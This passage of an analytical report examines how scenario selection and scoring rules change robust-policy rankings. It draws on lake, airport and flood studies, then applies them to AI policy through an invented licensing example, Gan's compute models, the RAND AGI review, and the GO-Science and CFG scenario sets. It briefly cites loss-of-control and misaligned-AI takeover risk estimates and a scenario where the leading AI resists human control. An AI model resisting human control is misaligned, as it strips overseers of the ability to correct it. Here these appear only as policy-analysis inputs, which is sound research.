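Three of the eleven rules sometimes gave very different rankings for different sets. Two of them measure the shape of a policy's scores rather than their level. Percentile-based skewness compares how far the 10th and 90th percentiles lie from the median. A policy with scores of 1, 2 and 3 at those three points has zero skewness, and so does one with 7, 8 and 9. If the second policy's median rises to 8.1, its skewness becomes negative, although its scores have hardly changed. Percentile-based peakedness uses four percentiles to measure how sharply the scores cluster, and it can be just as unstable.

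The third rule adds up how far a policy's worse scores fall below its own median. A policy that scores 2 in every future never falls below its median, so this rule ranks it above a policy whose scores vary between 6 and 10.

The best-case rule caused problems only for reliability. Almost every policy keeps the lake below the threshold all the time in some favourable future, so most policies tie at 100%. Suppose 99 of 100 policies reach 100% in one set of futures, and policy A reaches 99%. In another set, only policy B falls short. The two rankings are nearly identical, but tau-b is about −0.01, because it gives no credit for ties and the two sets disagree on the only pair untied in both, A and B. A low tau-b here means that the rule barely separates the policies, not that the ranking reversed.

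### What sets of 20 can't show about sets of five

McPhail and colleagues tested no set with fewer than 20 futures, while a panel of experts might study three to five. A rough calculation shows why that matters. Suppose an analyst draws k futures at random and compares two policies by their means. If g is the true gap between them and s is the standard deviation of that gap from one future to the next, the chance that the better policy comes out ahead is about

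Φ(√k × g/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| g/s | 3 futures | 5 futures | 20 futures | 100 futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 87% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.16 (licensing and resilience) | 61% | 64% | 76% | 94% |

For pairs like those in the first two rows, going from 20 futures to 100 makes almost no difference, which is consistent with the lake results. But for the middle row, cutting the futures from 20 to three raises the chance of error from about 1% to 19%. A ranking can therefore be stable across all the sets that McPhail and colleagues tried and still be unreliable in a study of three futures. *Optimal Scenario Reduction for One- and Two-Stage Robust Optimization* has the closest test of such a small set, comparing 100 scenarios with five, but it concerned worst-case costs, not means.

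The pool of policies is another limitation. McPhail and colleagues found their 4,611 policies by optimising for a single reference future. They ran the search from 50 random starting points and merged the results. They say that the choice of futures might matter more or less with a smaller pool, and that their specific results probably apply only to this case.

In *Guidance framework and software for understanding and achieving system robustness*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2021) removed part of this limitation in a smaller test on the same lake. They optimised the policies across many futures at once, then ranked them on one measure in each of five sets of 20 futures. All five sets came from Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly over the range of each input. The policies' values typically differed by about 30% between sets, while tau-b ranged from roughly 0.7 to 1.0.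 The researchers call these rankings very stable, but without ties a tau of 0.7 means that 15% of pairs change order. Mostly the same researchers ran both tests, so the second isn't an independent replication.

### When the range of futures decides the winner

The airport-planning experiment did produce a reversal. An early version of that work, *Assessing the Efficacy of Adaptive Airport Strategic Planning* (Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau, 2010), compared two plans for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The static plan followed the usual practice of forecasting demand and drawing up a blueprint to meet it. Under the adaptive plan, managers monitored conditions and took actions agreed in advance when an indicator passed a set value.

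Across a large range of futures, the adaptive plan's outcomes varied less than the static plan's. Kwakkel and colleagues concluded that the adaptive plan reduced the risk of bad outcomes without giving up much of the potential for good ones, and they recommended adaptive over traditional planning. But McPhail and colleagues report that in the 2012 version, the static plan performed better over a narrow range of demand. The recommendation therefore depends on treating the wide range as plausible, and a planner who trusted the demand forecast could draw the opposite conclusion from the same model.

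As an invented example, suppose demand differs from the forecast by x, which can be positive or negative. The static plan scores 10 − 2|x| because it fits the forecast well but does much worse when the forecast is wrong. The adaptive plan scores 8 − 0.5|x| because its flexibility lowers its score when the forecast is right but reduces the effect of an error. The table shows each plan's mean and worst scores when all errors from −w to w are equally likely.

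| Largest miss, w | Static: mean | Adaptive: mean | Static: worst case | Adaptive: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7.75 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 7.5 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

The adaptive plan ranks above the static plan once w, the largest demand miss considered, exceeds 1.33 under the worst-case rule or 2.67 under the mean rule. If demand can actually miss by as much as 4, an analyst who considers misses only up to 2 will choose the static plan under the mean rule, even with 10,000 futures.

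The lake study was not designed to detect this kind of error. It varied how the futures were distributed between bad and good conditions, but it didn't deliberately compare a narrow range of futures with a wide one. It also tested no adaptive policies, whose main advantage is in the futures that a narrow range leaves out.

A similar reversal occurred in a simulation of competing businesses. McPhail and colleagues report that Phadnis (2019) used the simulation to compare four approaches to making decisions and found that none was best under every set of futures. Which approach did better depended on whether the set was narrow or wide.

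The same thing happens in the licensing example, although none of its policies is adaptive. Across F1 to F3, where progress is slow or steady, the means are 4.0 for licensing, 6.33 for resilience and 6.67 for open access, which reverses the full-set order. Dropping only F1 and F6, the two ends of the range, puts resilience first with 6.0, against 5.75 for licensing and 5.25 for open access.

Later work at Schiphol also favoured adaptation. Yzer, Walker and colleagues (2014) found in *Dynamic adaptive policies* that an adaptive policy had better costs and benefits than a static one. They call this a first indication that such policies might help large projects.

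All these results come from models. Kwakkel and colleagues compare testing plans by computer to testing medicines on animals, and rank computer tests below experiments with real decision-makers and case studies of actual plans. McPhail and colleagues recommend workshops with decision-makers to find out whether the choice of futures affects real decisions.

### Changing the rule instead of the futures

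Changing the scoring rule can change a ranking even when the futures stay the same. In 2018 McPhail and colleagues compared rules on three planning problems: water supply in southern Adelaide (72 options, 125 futures), the operation of Lake Como in Italy (19 options, 28 futures), and flood protection on the Waas, a hypothetical river modelled on part of the Rhine delta (11 options, 3,000 futures). The table gives the percentage of pairs of options that two rules ranked the same way.

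| Rules compared | Adelaide: supply | Como: floods | Como: irrigation | Waas: damage | Waas: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and largest regret | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |
| Mean and worst case | 41 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Worst case and best case | 49 | 49 | 68 | 95 | 82 |
| Mean and deviations below the median | 67 | 92 | 11 | 87 | 78 |
| Mean and peakedness | 9 | 45 | 24 | 40 | 47 |

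McPhail and colleagues found that whether two rules agreed depended most on the rules' last step, in which the analyst combines the selected scores into one number. Rules that take a mean, a sum or a single score usually agreed with one another, while rules that measure shape usually disagreed with the rest.

They also argue that two options keep the same order under any rule if their relative performance is the same in every future. Apart from ties, this is true of the mean, worst-case, best-case and regret rules. It isn't true of rules based on the shape of the distribution of scores, since an option can be worse in every future and still have a more attractive distribution.

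Ties account for most of the apparent disagreement between the mean and the worst case in the 41% figure for Adelaide. In the values McPhail gives, 56 of the 72 options have a reliability of 0% in the worst future, meaning that supply doesn't meet demand in any year. Pairs among those 56 options make up 1,540 of the 2,556 pairs, or 60%, and the worst-case rule can't separate any of them. The 56 options' average reliability ranges from 34% to 71%, so the rule treats some very different options as equal. The other 16 options beat all 56 under both rules.

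Among the options for irrigation from Lake Como, the one with the highest average reliability, 79%, ranks worst when options are judged by deviations below their own median. The option with the lowest average, 70%, ranks best by that rule. McPhail and colleagues attribute this reversal to climate projections of less water in summer, which affect the options unevenly.

Lake Como is also an example of how ranking options separately for each measure can make a decision look easier than it is. The option that ranks last for irrigation under the mean, worst-case and regret rules ranks first for flood protection under all three. The lake's managers cannot work out how to trade flood protection against irrigation by changing the futures or the rule used within either measure.

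On the Waas, rankings by flood damage were the most stable. The seven rules that don't use skewness, peakedness or deviations below the median agreed on at least 95% of pairs. The options differ widely in flood damage, which is on average about 16 times as high under the worst option as under the best.

### Checking a particular ranking

In 2021 McPhail and colleagues turned these comparisons into a procedure. Analysts who are unsure which futures or rules to use should calculate the ranking under every candidate and see whether it changes. If the ranking stays the same, they can choose the leading policy. Otherwise they have to use judgement or accept that they can't identify the most robust policy.

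The simplest version is to drop one future at a time. The table does this for the licensing example under the mean rule.

| Future dropped | L | R | O | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 | L, R, O |
| F2 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 5.2 | L, O, R |
| F3 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 4.0 | L, R, O |
| F4 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 | L, then R and O tied |
| F5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | L and R tied, then O |
| F6 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 | R and O tied, then L |

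The full order stays the same in only two of the six cases, so the government has little reason to rely on resilience ranking above open access. Licensing's first place is better supported, since it ranks first alone in four cases and ties for first in another. It loses first place only when the analyst drops F6, the future in which people lose control of AI. The case for licensing therefore depends heavily on whether F6 belongs in the set and how much weight it gets, and adding more futures like the other five would not settle that.

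## How AI differs from water, energy and climate planning

Water, energy and climate planners can often use a model or a historical record to decide how much weight to give an extreme future like F6. Most methods for choosing scenarios come from these fields and rely on conditions that hold fairly well for power networks and reservoirs. Most of those conditions don't hold for AI policy, although not every violation changes how policies rank.

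### Filling the score table

An electricity company can calculate what a generator schedule would cost on a calm or windy day because its engineers know fuel prices and the network's limits. A researcher can therefore fill a table of 160,000 scores by computer. No model of AI policy has proved reliable enough to generate scores this way.

The best-known models of AI progress estimate dates and speeds. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review them for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. (Language models drafted most of the text, and researchers directed and checked it.) Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, partly from estimates of the human brain's computing power. Tom Davidson's model estimates how quickly AI would speed up further AI research. A newer model, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence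 Explosion* (2026), estimates how likely such a feedback loop is to cause an explosion in AI capabilities. Learning one input, the rate at which AI gets more research done per unit of computing power, would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty. This suggests where a policy to slow AI might act, but it doesn't measure how well any policy would perform.

Some models do score policies. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research into stronger models and safety research. The model compares six rules for pacing development, including pauses and a cap on monthly risk, by their effects on the risk of catastrophe, the delay and the services customers lose. The chance per month of losing control of AI is

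[h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S),

where F is the capability of the best model, h(F) is the danger of having that model in use, k(F) is the danger of each further step in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower development doesn't reduce the total danger from the steps, and it lengthens the exposure to models already in use. Delay therefore lowers the risk only if safety research makes good use of the extra time.

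The model's rankings depend on quantities that nobody has measured. At full speed, the risk of catastrophe is 75% over 18 months. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results stay useful, a 12-month pause works best at the start, when it cuts the risk to 15%. But if stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end of the period, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then, a pause that starts in month 9 leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

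A companion paper by Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking extra computing power for safety from customers with taking it from research into stronger models. Customers are the cheaper source if that research takes less than about 64% of the total and customers can use all the computing power it frees when it ends. In the accounts of one leading AI company, at least 73% of computing costs are for something other than serving paying customers, which makes research the cheaper source. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the same model to agreements on restraining AI.

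These models show that computers can score some AI policies, but the inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that they are judgements, not estimates. The model could help an analyst score licensing in F5 and F6, but the only catastrophe it includes is loss of control, so it could not help score resilience in a future where people misuse open models.

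### Agreeing on weights and distances

Wind forecasters soon learn how good their forecasts were, so they have little reason to disagree for long. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, differ by decades:

- Some leaders of AI companies expect it within one to four years.
- Prediction markets and models based on computing power put their central estimates in the 2030s.
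- The median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Part of this spread comes from differences in definition. Rewording a question can move the median by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, at the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

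Estimates of the danger vary just as widely. The AI Futures Project's example puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development runs at full speed. Gan contrasts this with the forecasting group Samotsvety's 25% estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and with medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. These figures don't all describe the same event, but an analyst who needs a weight for F6 could defend any of them. The table shows the mean scores in the licensing example when F6 gets each of these weights and the other five futures split the remainder equally.

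| Weight on F6 | Licensing | Resilience | Open access | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.29 | 5.56 | 5.51 | R, O, L |
| 10% | 5.38 | 5.32 | 5.22 | L, R, O |
| 25% | 5.65 | 4.60 | 4.35 | L, R, O |
| 75% | 6.55 | 2.20 | 1.45 | L, R, O |

Licensing ranks first if the weight on F6 is above about 9%. Raising the weight from 5% to 10%, both ordinary answers from AI researchers, therefore changes which policy ranks first, although raising it from 25% to 75% leaves the order unchanged.

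Disagreement about the level of risk matters less when policies differ only in how they reduce it. In the companion paper, Gan finds that the cheaper source of computing power for safety is the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75% or 25%, because a lower baseline risk shrinks the benefit of both sources in the same proportion. The level matters in the licensing example because the scores also count a policy's costs when little goes wrong.

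Experts also disagree about how AI development works, which makes it hard to say how far apart two futures are. Everyone who uses the Lake Problem accepts its equations, but Sarma and colleagues describe disputes over whether current methods can lead to AGI, how fast AI would spread through the economy, and how quickly capabilities would grow after AI matched people. Some researchers expect AI-driven research to compress years of progress into months or weeks. Others expect fast but continuous growth over several years, and still others expect bottlenecks to delay progress for a decade or more.

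Writers on AI measure the speed of progress differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a transition slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. AI might improve enormously inside laboratories within months but take years to affect the economy. An analyst using Bostrom's measure would place this future near F5 and F6, the fast-progress futures, while one using economic growth might place it near F1. A selection method based on distance would then merge this future with different ones depending on the analyst.

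### Policies that change which future occurs

Switching on a power plant doesn't change the wind, and a new reservoir has little effect on next year's rain. Analysts in these fields can therefore give each future one weight and use it for every policy. But a licensing law for AI is meant to make loss of control less likely. If it works, the loss-of-control future, F6, should get less weight under licensing than under open access.

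The value of a policy p is then

V(p) = sum over futures f of w(f | p) × s(p, f),

where w(f | p) is the weight of future f if the government adopts p. With weights like these, an error that affects every policy equally no longer cancels out. Suppose that licensing moves half of the weight on F6 to F5, the future in which people keep control, so that F6 has a weight of 1/12 under licensing and 1/6 under resilience. Licensing's mean is then 5.58, and it leads resilience by 0.58. If the experts now decide that losing control is so bad that every policy should score 10 points less in F6, the lead grows to 1.42. Under common weights, this correction would have changed nothing.

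The scores must therefore measure how good the outcome is, not how useful the policy is in the circumstances. In the example, licensing scores 7 when control is lost and 3 when progress is slow and little goes wrong. Those scores make sense as measures of usefulness, but combining them with policy-dependent weights could penalise licensing for preventing loss of control, as it was meant to do.

One solution is to define each future so that no policy can change it, as in Savage's theory. For example, a future might be "people keep control under licensing but lose it under resilience or open access". The same weights then apply to every policy again, but there are many more futures. If each of three policies can lead to any of the six original futures, there are 6³ = 216 combinations. With ten policies, there are more than 60 million.

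Policy-dependent weights require forecasts of how likely each scenario is under each policy, which forecasters rarely supply. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend asking for forecasts conditional on different choices. Gan's model includes part of the effect, since five of its six rules alter how soon the company reaches each level of capability. But in the model, computing power grows at the same rate under every rule, the company always complies, and the rival matters only as a deadline. A treaty might do much of its good or harm through its effects on computing growth, compliance and the rival.

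### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a rainfall forecast, an AI forecast can affect the outcome, which Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, and pessimistic ones may slow it. Their main example is Moore's Law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady rate. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a planning target, and Gordon Moore said it had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

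A scenario study can also make its own ranking wrong by changing how likely a scenario is. Suppose the right weight on F6 is 10%, which puts licensing first. If a widely read study of F6 leads AI companies to take precautions that reduce the right weight to 7%, resilience moves into first place and licensing drops to last. The government would then have a ranking that was correct only before the study was published. This would still be a good outcome, because the study would have made the catastrophe less likely.

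Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. An analyst who treats five similar forecasts as five independent pieces of evidence may put too much weight on the future they describe.

### Facts that move during a study

AI can change considerably in the time it takes to write a report, while a river basin usually changes little. While Sarma and colleagues were writing their review, four AI companies released major new models within 25 days. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 needed two updates before the end of the year because capabilities were advancing too quickly for its annual schedule. Forecasts also change quickly. The researchers' median forecast of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the median in a survey taken only a year before.

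A Delphi exercise with several rounds can take months, so conditions may change considerably between the panel's first scores and its last. The problem would be worst during a rapid acceleration. In Gan's 18-month full-speed scenario, capability rises through the upper half of its range in the last 3 months, and three quarters of the danger comes in those months. A six-month study that began a year into the acceleration would finish just as the acceleration ended.

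### When one future outweighs the rest

In the power problems where researchers tested selection methods, a poor decision usually raised costs by a few percent. A future in which people lose control of AI could be worse than the others by a factor too large for a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose the gaps between policies in F6 are really 100 times as large, so that licensing leads resilience by 600 points instead of 6, and resilience leads open access by 100 instead of 1. The table shows the gaps between the policies' mean scores.

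| | L minus R | R minus O |
|---|---|---|
| Original gaps, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| F6 gaps × 100, equal weights | 99.5 | 16.7 |
| F6 gaps × 100, F6 weighted 1% | 5.41 | 1.00 |
| F6 gaps × 100, F6 weighted 0.01% | −0.54 | 0.01 |
| F6 dropped | −0.60 | 0 |

With equal weights, F6 alone determines the ranking, which would stay the same even if the experts replaced every score in the other five futures with any number from 0 to 10. Licensing comes first as long as F6 has a weight of more than about one in a thousand, but falls to last place if the analyst drops F6.

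When the stakes are larger, some disagreements about probability therefore no longer affect which policy ranks first. People who put the chance of losing control at 5%, 25% or 75% would all rank licensing first, although at the original stakes the person at 5% would have ranked it last. The remaining dispute is with people who consider F6 practically impossible or reject it as a subject for study.

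They also make the results very sensitive to small errors within F6. Resilience scores only one point higher than open access there on the original scale. If the experts mistakenly reversed those two scores, open access should lead resilience by 16.7 in the mean, and studying the other futures carefully would not reveal the mistake.

Random selection does badly here. If one future in 729 has gaps this large, a random set of six futures includes it less than 1% of the time. When it is included and all six are weighted equally, its weight is about 120 times what it was in the full set.

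Critics can reasonably object to letting one future dominate. Sarma and colleagues note that appeals to catastrophic risk can justify almost any level of precaution if taken to extremes, and that the harm from bad regulation is easy to overlook because nobody can count the innovations it prevented. The factor of 100 is invented, and a critic could also invent a future in which licensing causes large losses, for example by entrenching a few powerful companies. The mean rule would then depend on the relative weights of two extreme futures, and there is very little evidence for setting those weights.

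### What the RAND review concludes

Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it hasn't arrived, and that success with short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. Single teams or individuals built most of the influential forecasting models, and independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results or test the assumptions. Sarma and colleagues think the most reliable signals are trends in computing power and investment, along with the general shift towards earlier forecasts, and they consider predictions of a particular year unreliable.

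Since they don't expect this uncertainty to clear up in time, they divide policies by how much each depends on when AGI arrives. Governments should build technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track progress and forums for international coordination, whenever they expect AGI to arrive. Other policies depend on the date. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense if AGI is close, and waiting to see how jobs change makes sense if it is distant. For policies like these, governments should state their assumption about timing and plan when to reassess it.

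This division is a sensible starting point, but it comes from judgement, not from scoring each policy across many futures. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations may not mature in time if AGI comes within a few years, so even the policies meant to work across all timelines would do worse in the shortest ones. The division also leaves the hardest choices open. Nearly everyone can support better evaluation of AI systems, but the choice between licensing and open access depends on assumptions that people disagree about.

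### The dispute over exploratory modelling

Supporters of exploratory modelling see these difficulties as a reason to run more simulations. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that plans based on a forecast fail either because the parties can't agree on the forecast or because they trust it and events turn out differently. The paper recommends testing policies across hundreds of plausible futures instead. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance and values it for revealing unintended consequences, not for prediction.

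An AI policy model might simulate companies, governments and users who respond to one another's decisions. Analysts would run it tens of thousands of times with different assumptions, use scenario discovery to find the conditions in which a policy fails, and prepare a response to them. The simulation would include policy feedback because a licensing law, for example, would change what the simulated companies do.

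Skeptics question whether the results would contain any information about the real world. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, reports the objection that extinction scenarios assume a simple, predictable model of AI development that has no basis in how AI works. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that when growth is exponential or faster, uncertainty grows so quickly that a mean or median forecast may be of little use for decisions. For example, a quantity that doubles every six months grows 64-fold in three years, while one that doubles every four months grows 512-fold. A modeller who can't choose between those rates will produce scenarios that differ by a factor of eight after three years and a factor of 32 after five.

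Supporters can answer that a wide range of futures isn't a problem because they don't average over it. This answer covers uncertain inputs, but not a model whose equations are wrong. Ten thousand runs of one model all use the same equations and repeat the same errors, and if many think tanks adopted that model, they would repeat them too. Running several models built on rival theories would help more than running one model more times.

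The doubters' argument seems strong against using a simulation to fill the score table and then trusting the resulting ranking, but it is weaker against using one to find out which disagreements matter. Gan's results on timing are useful for this second purpose even to someone who rejects the 75% figure, because they draw attention to whether safety research gets more productive as models improve and whether its results remain useful. Researchers can at least begin to study both questions.

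To build a realistic simulation, modellers would also need to know how companies and governments would respond to events, which most of them currently keep to themselves. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would describe scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what they would do and what would trigger it. The registry is meant to improve coordination in a crisis, but modellers could also use the plans in place of some of their guesses. Companies may resist, since vague plans preserve their freedom to act and their bargaining power.

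### Climate policy as a precedent

Climate policy shares many of these features. A carbon tax changes future emissions, so it affects which future occurs. A forecast of cheap solar power can attract the investment that makes it cheap. Economists disagree about how to value the damage from warming, and unlikely but extreme warming can dominate a calculation. Yet analysts model climate policy, and governments use the results. On this view, AI differs from climate only in degree.

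This is largely right. Sarma and colleagues compare forecasting based on computing power to early climate projection and to pandemic planning, where the stakes are high and events are too rare to provide regular feedback. They contrast this with weather forecasting and macroeconomics, where competing groups have improved their models over decades. If the difference is that AI forecasting is less mature, more independent models and more testing should narrow it.

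But the differences of degree are large. Climate modellers can test their models against established physics and more than a century of temperature records, and the climate changes slowly enough to give them time to correct mistakes. AI modellers have no comparable theory of how capabilities grow, and under the shortest timelines they would not have decades to develop one.

The comparison also depends on who is deciding. A city planning a sea wall can treat sea-level rise as given because its own emissions barely affect it, but a large country setting climate policy can't. Similarly, a hospital or small country preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks has little influence on how fast AI advances, so it can keep the weight on each future the same whichever policy it is evaluating, as a reservoir manager does. The governments that host the leading AI companies can't do this, because their choices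 help determine which future occurs.

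## How published AI scenario sets were narrowed

Teams that publish AI scenarios choose them without a score table. Most start with morphological analysis, in which they list every combination of values for a few factors and remove the inconsistent ones. They then use judgement to choose among the rest. Any of these cuts can change how policies rank, even if it makes good sense for other reasons.

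### Five scenarios from 32 combinations

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published *AI 2030 Scenarios* in 2025, but it had prepared the scenarios quickly in 2023 for the UK's AI Safety Summit. With advice from more than 70 experts, it chose five uncertainties: how capable AI will be, who will have access to it, how safe it will be, how much people will use it, and how far countries will cooperate.

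The Government Office for Science gave each of five uncertainties two extreme outcomes for 2030, which makes 32 combinations. According to the updated edition of its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the team then checked each outcome against every other and eliminated implausible or incoherent combinations. Thirteen remained, and experts voted for the five they considered "most diverse and informative".

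Checking outcomes in pairs saves work because ruling out one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations. The ten outcomes make 40 pairs in which the two outcomes belong to different uncertainties. Removing an impossible future can't distort a policy ranking, since its weight should be zero, but removing a merely implausible one can if the policies differ enough in it.

The vote left more room for judgement, since there are 1,287 ways to choose five scenarios from 13. If the experts voted on scenarios one at a time, they could have chosen several similar ones, because diversity depends on the whole set. People can also learn a lot about AI from a scenario in which the policies they are comparing perform about equally well.

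The table shows how GO-Science scored both editions' scenarios from 1 (low) to 5 (high). GO-Science treated job displacement as a separate uncertainty only in 2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Safety | Access | Cooperation | Use | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | | | | | | |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | – |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | – |
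| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | – |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | – |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | – |
| **2026** | | | | | | |
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

In the 2023 set, cooperation never scores above 3, although half of the original 32 combinations had high cooperation. A policy that needs willing foreign partners would have faced poor conditions in all five scenarios. Compared with that policy, a purely domestic one would probably have looked better in these five scenarios than across the original 32.

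GO-Science also deliberately left out largely benign scenarios. Its scenarios contain no UK policy response, and most of the experts thought that managing the risks would require one.

### How GO-Science revised the set

The 2026 edition has six uncertainties, each on a five-point scale, which allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. GO-Science says it used the same method as before, but it reports no new shortlist or vote. The changes it lists are revisions of the earlier set. Four scenarios adapt old ones, and GO-Science added a fifth, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

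GO-Science merged two 2023 scenarios, Unpredictable Advanced AI and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, into Take-Off. Augmented Growth took the place of Unpredictable Advanced AI. GO-Science explained that the merged scenarios overlapped because both covered the risk of misaligned AI. But their scores differ by a total of 11 points, more than those of eight of the other nine pairs in the 2023 set. The merger removed every scenario in which the most capable AI is widely accessible, little used or fairly safe. In the 2026 set, AI that capable appears only in Take-Off, where governments restrict access and the leading system resists human control.

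The comparable merger in the licensing example combines F5 into F6, and it preserves the policy ranking only if F5's weight is added to F6's. Readers of a published set are more likely to weight the remaining scenarios equally, which would leave licensing and resilience tied.

The set also links capability with adoption, since all three scenarios with a capability score of 3 or more have an adoption score of 4 or 5. GO-Science acknowledges that laws, culture or restricted access could keep adoption low even if AI were very capable. A programme that helps businesses adopt AI would be most useful in that future, which the set leaves out, so testing policies against the set would probably undervalue the programme relative to, say, retraining for displaced workers.

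Even the lowest capability score, 1, means AI systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, so the set doesn't test policies against a complete halt in progress.

Users of the scenarios may narrow the set further. The Department of Health and Social Care kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It assumed advanced AI because it wanted to study how the health and care system would use, govern and benefit from it. This focus is reasonable, but it removes both scenarios in which progress slows. The remaining scenarios would not show the risk of wasting money on a hospital investment that pays off only if AI keeps improving. In the licensing example, dropping the two slow-progress futures, F1 and F2, gives means of 6.25 for licensing, 4.25 for resilience and 4.5 for open access, so open access overtakes resilience.

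### The open models that CFG left out

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five of them, each with two endings. The five scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete.

CFG began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions, such as where to invest billions or what to put in an international agreement. This resembles problem-driven reduction, except that CFG applied the test to parameters rather than whole futures. It then kept nine that it considered reasonably independent, dropping those that mostly caused or resulted from others.

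CFG left out information security at AI companies because poor security matters mainly through its effects, such as leaked models and faster Chinese progress. Leaving out a cause makes sense when the aim is to describe the world, but policies often act on causes. A government comparing ways to protect AI models from theft would want security to vary across the scenarios. CFG also left out job losses because they result from other factors, whereas GO-Science made them a separate uncertainty to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with its effect on employment.

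Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG looked at pairs and triplets of values and discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to decisions. It describes four such exclusions:

- AI research is not automated, and nobody has solved the problem of aligning very capable AI.
- AI research is not automated, but the US and China are in an escalating AI race.
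- One developer is at least a year ahead of all others, the US leads China by less than a year, and there is no international safety agreement.
- Powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, exist without large-scale misuse.

Together these exclusions left 210 of the 512 combinations. CFG then grouped these into about ten typical futures, and kept a variation separate only if it changed what the scenario implied for decisions. So most of the narrowing after the exclusions depended on CFG's judgment of which differences mattered.

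The third exclusion may remove more than CFG intended. CFG reasoned that a developer with a clear lead would be American, which would contradict a narrow US lead. But if a Chinese developer were a year ahead, the US lead over China would also be less than a year, because the US would have no lead. Read literally, the rule excludes a clear Chinese lead unless there is an international agreement. That future could matter a great deal when comparing export controls with other policies.

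CFG did not exclude harmless open models because it thought them unlikely. It considered misuse more relevant to anticipating problems, and it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. (The code it prints for this exclusion pairs powerful open models with inadequate guardrails, which doesn't match the wording and is probably a slip.)

There is a good case for this choice if the purpose is to prepare for trouble. A government needs less preparation for a future in which open models do no serious harm, and each added scenario takes up some of the reader's attention. In its main findings, CFG also credits open models with enabling innovation and preventing concentrations of power. One ending, "A bright winter", describes widely available AI without mass misuse, although the openly released models there are mostly older or smaller ones.

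But a future that requires little preparation can still matter when comparing policies. Restricting open models does the most harm in futures where those models would have done good. In the licensing example, dropping F1 and F3, where open access scores best, leaves means of 6.5 for licensing, 4.75 for resilience and 3.0 for open access. The order is unchanged, but resilience's lead over open access grows from 0.17 to 1.75, which makes a near tie look like a decisive difference.

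The order stays the same only because resilience was already slightly ahead. If open access scored 10 in F1 instead of 8, it would rank second across all six futures, with a mean of 5.17. It would still come last without F1 and F3, because its scores in the other four futures would not change. With the original scores, adding F3 back, much as GO-Science added Augmented Growth, reduces resilience's lead to 0.8.

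After the filtering, CFG consulted 20 experts, none with direct industry ties, and some of their comments changed which futures were in the set. The arms-race scenario originally led to open conflict. Reviewers suggested that rival powers might instead settle into a long standoff, so CFG added this as a second ending. After Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive models, CFG revised an ending of its take-off scenario to include more developers around the world. These changes probably made the set more realistic, but they also changed how many scenarios represent each kind of future. CFG considered assigning likelihoods and decided against it, so readers have no guidance on how to correct for this.

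### Policies written into the future

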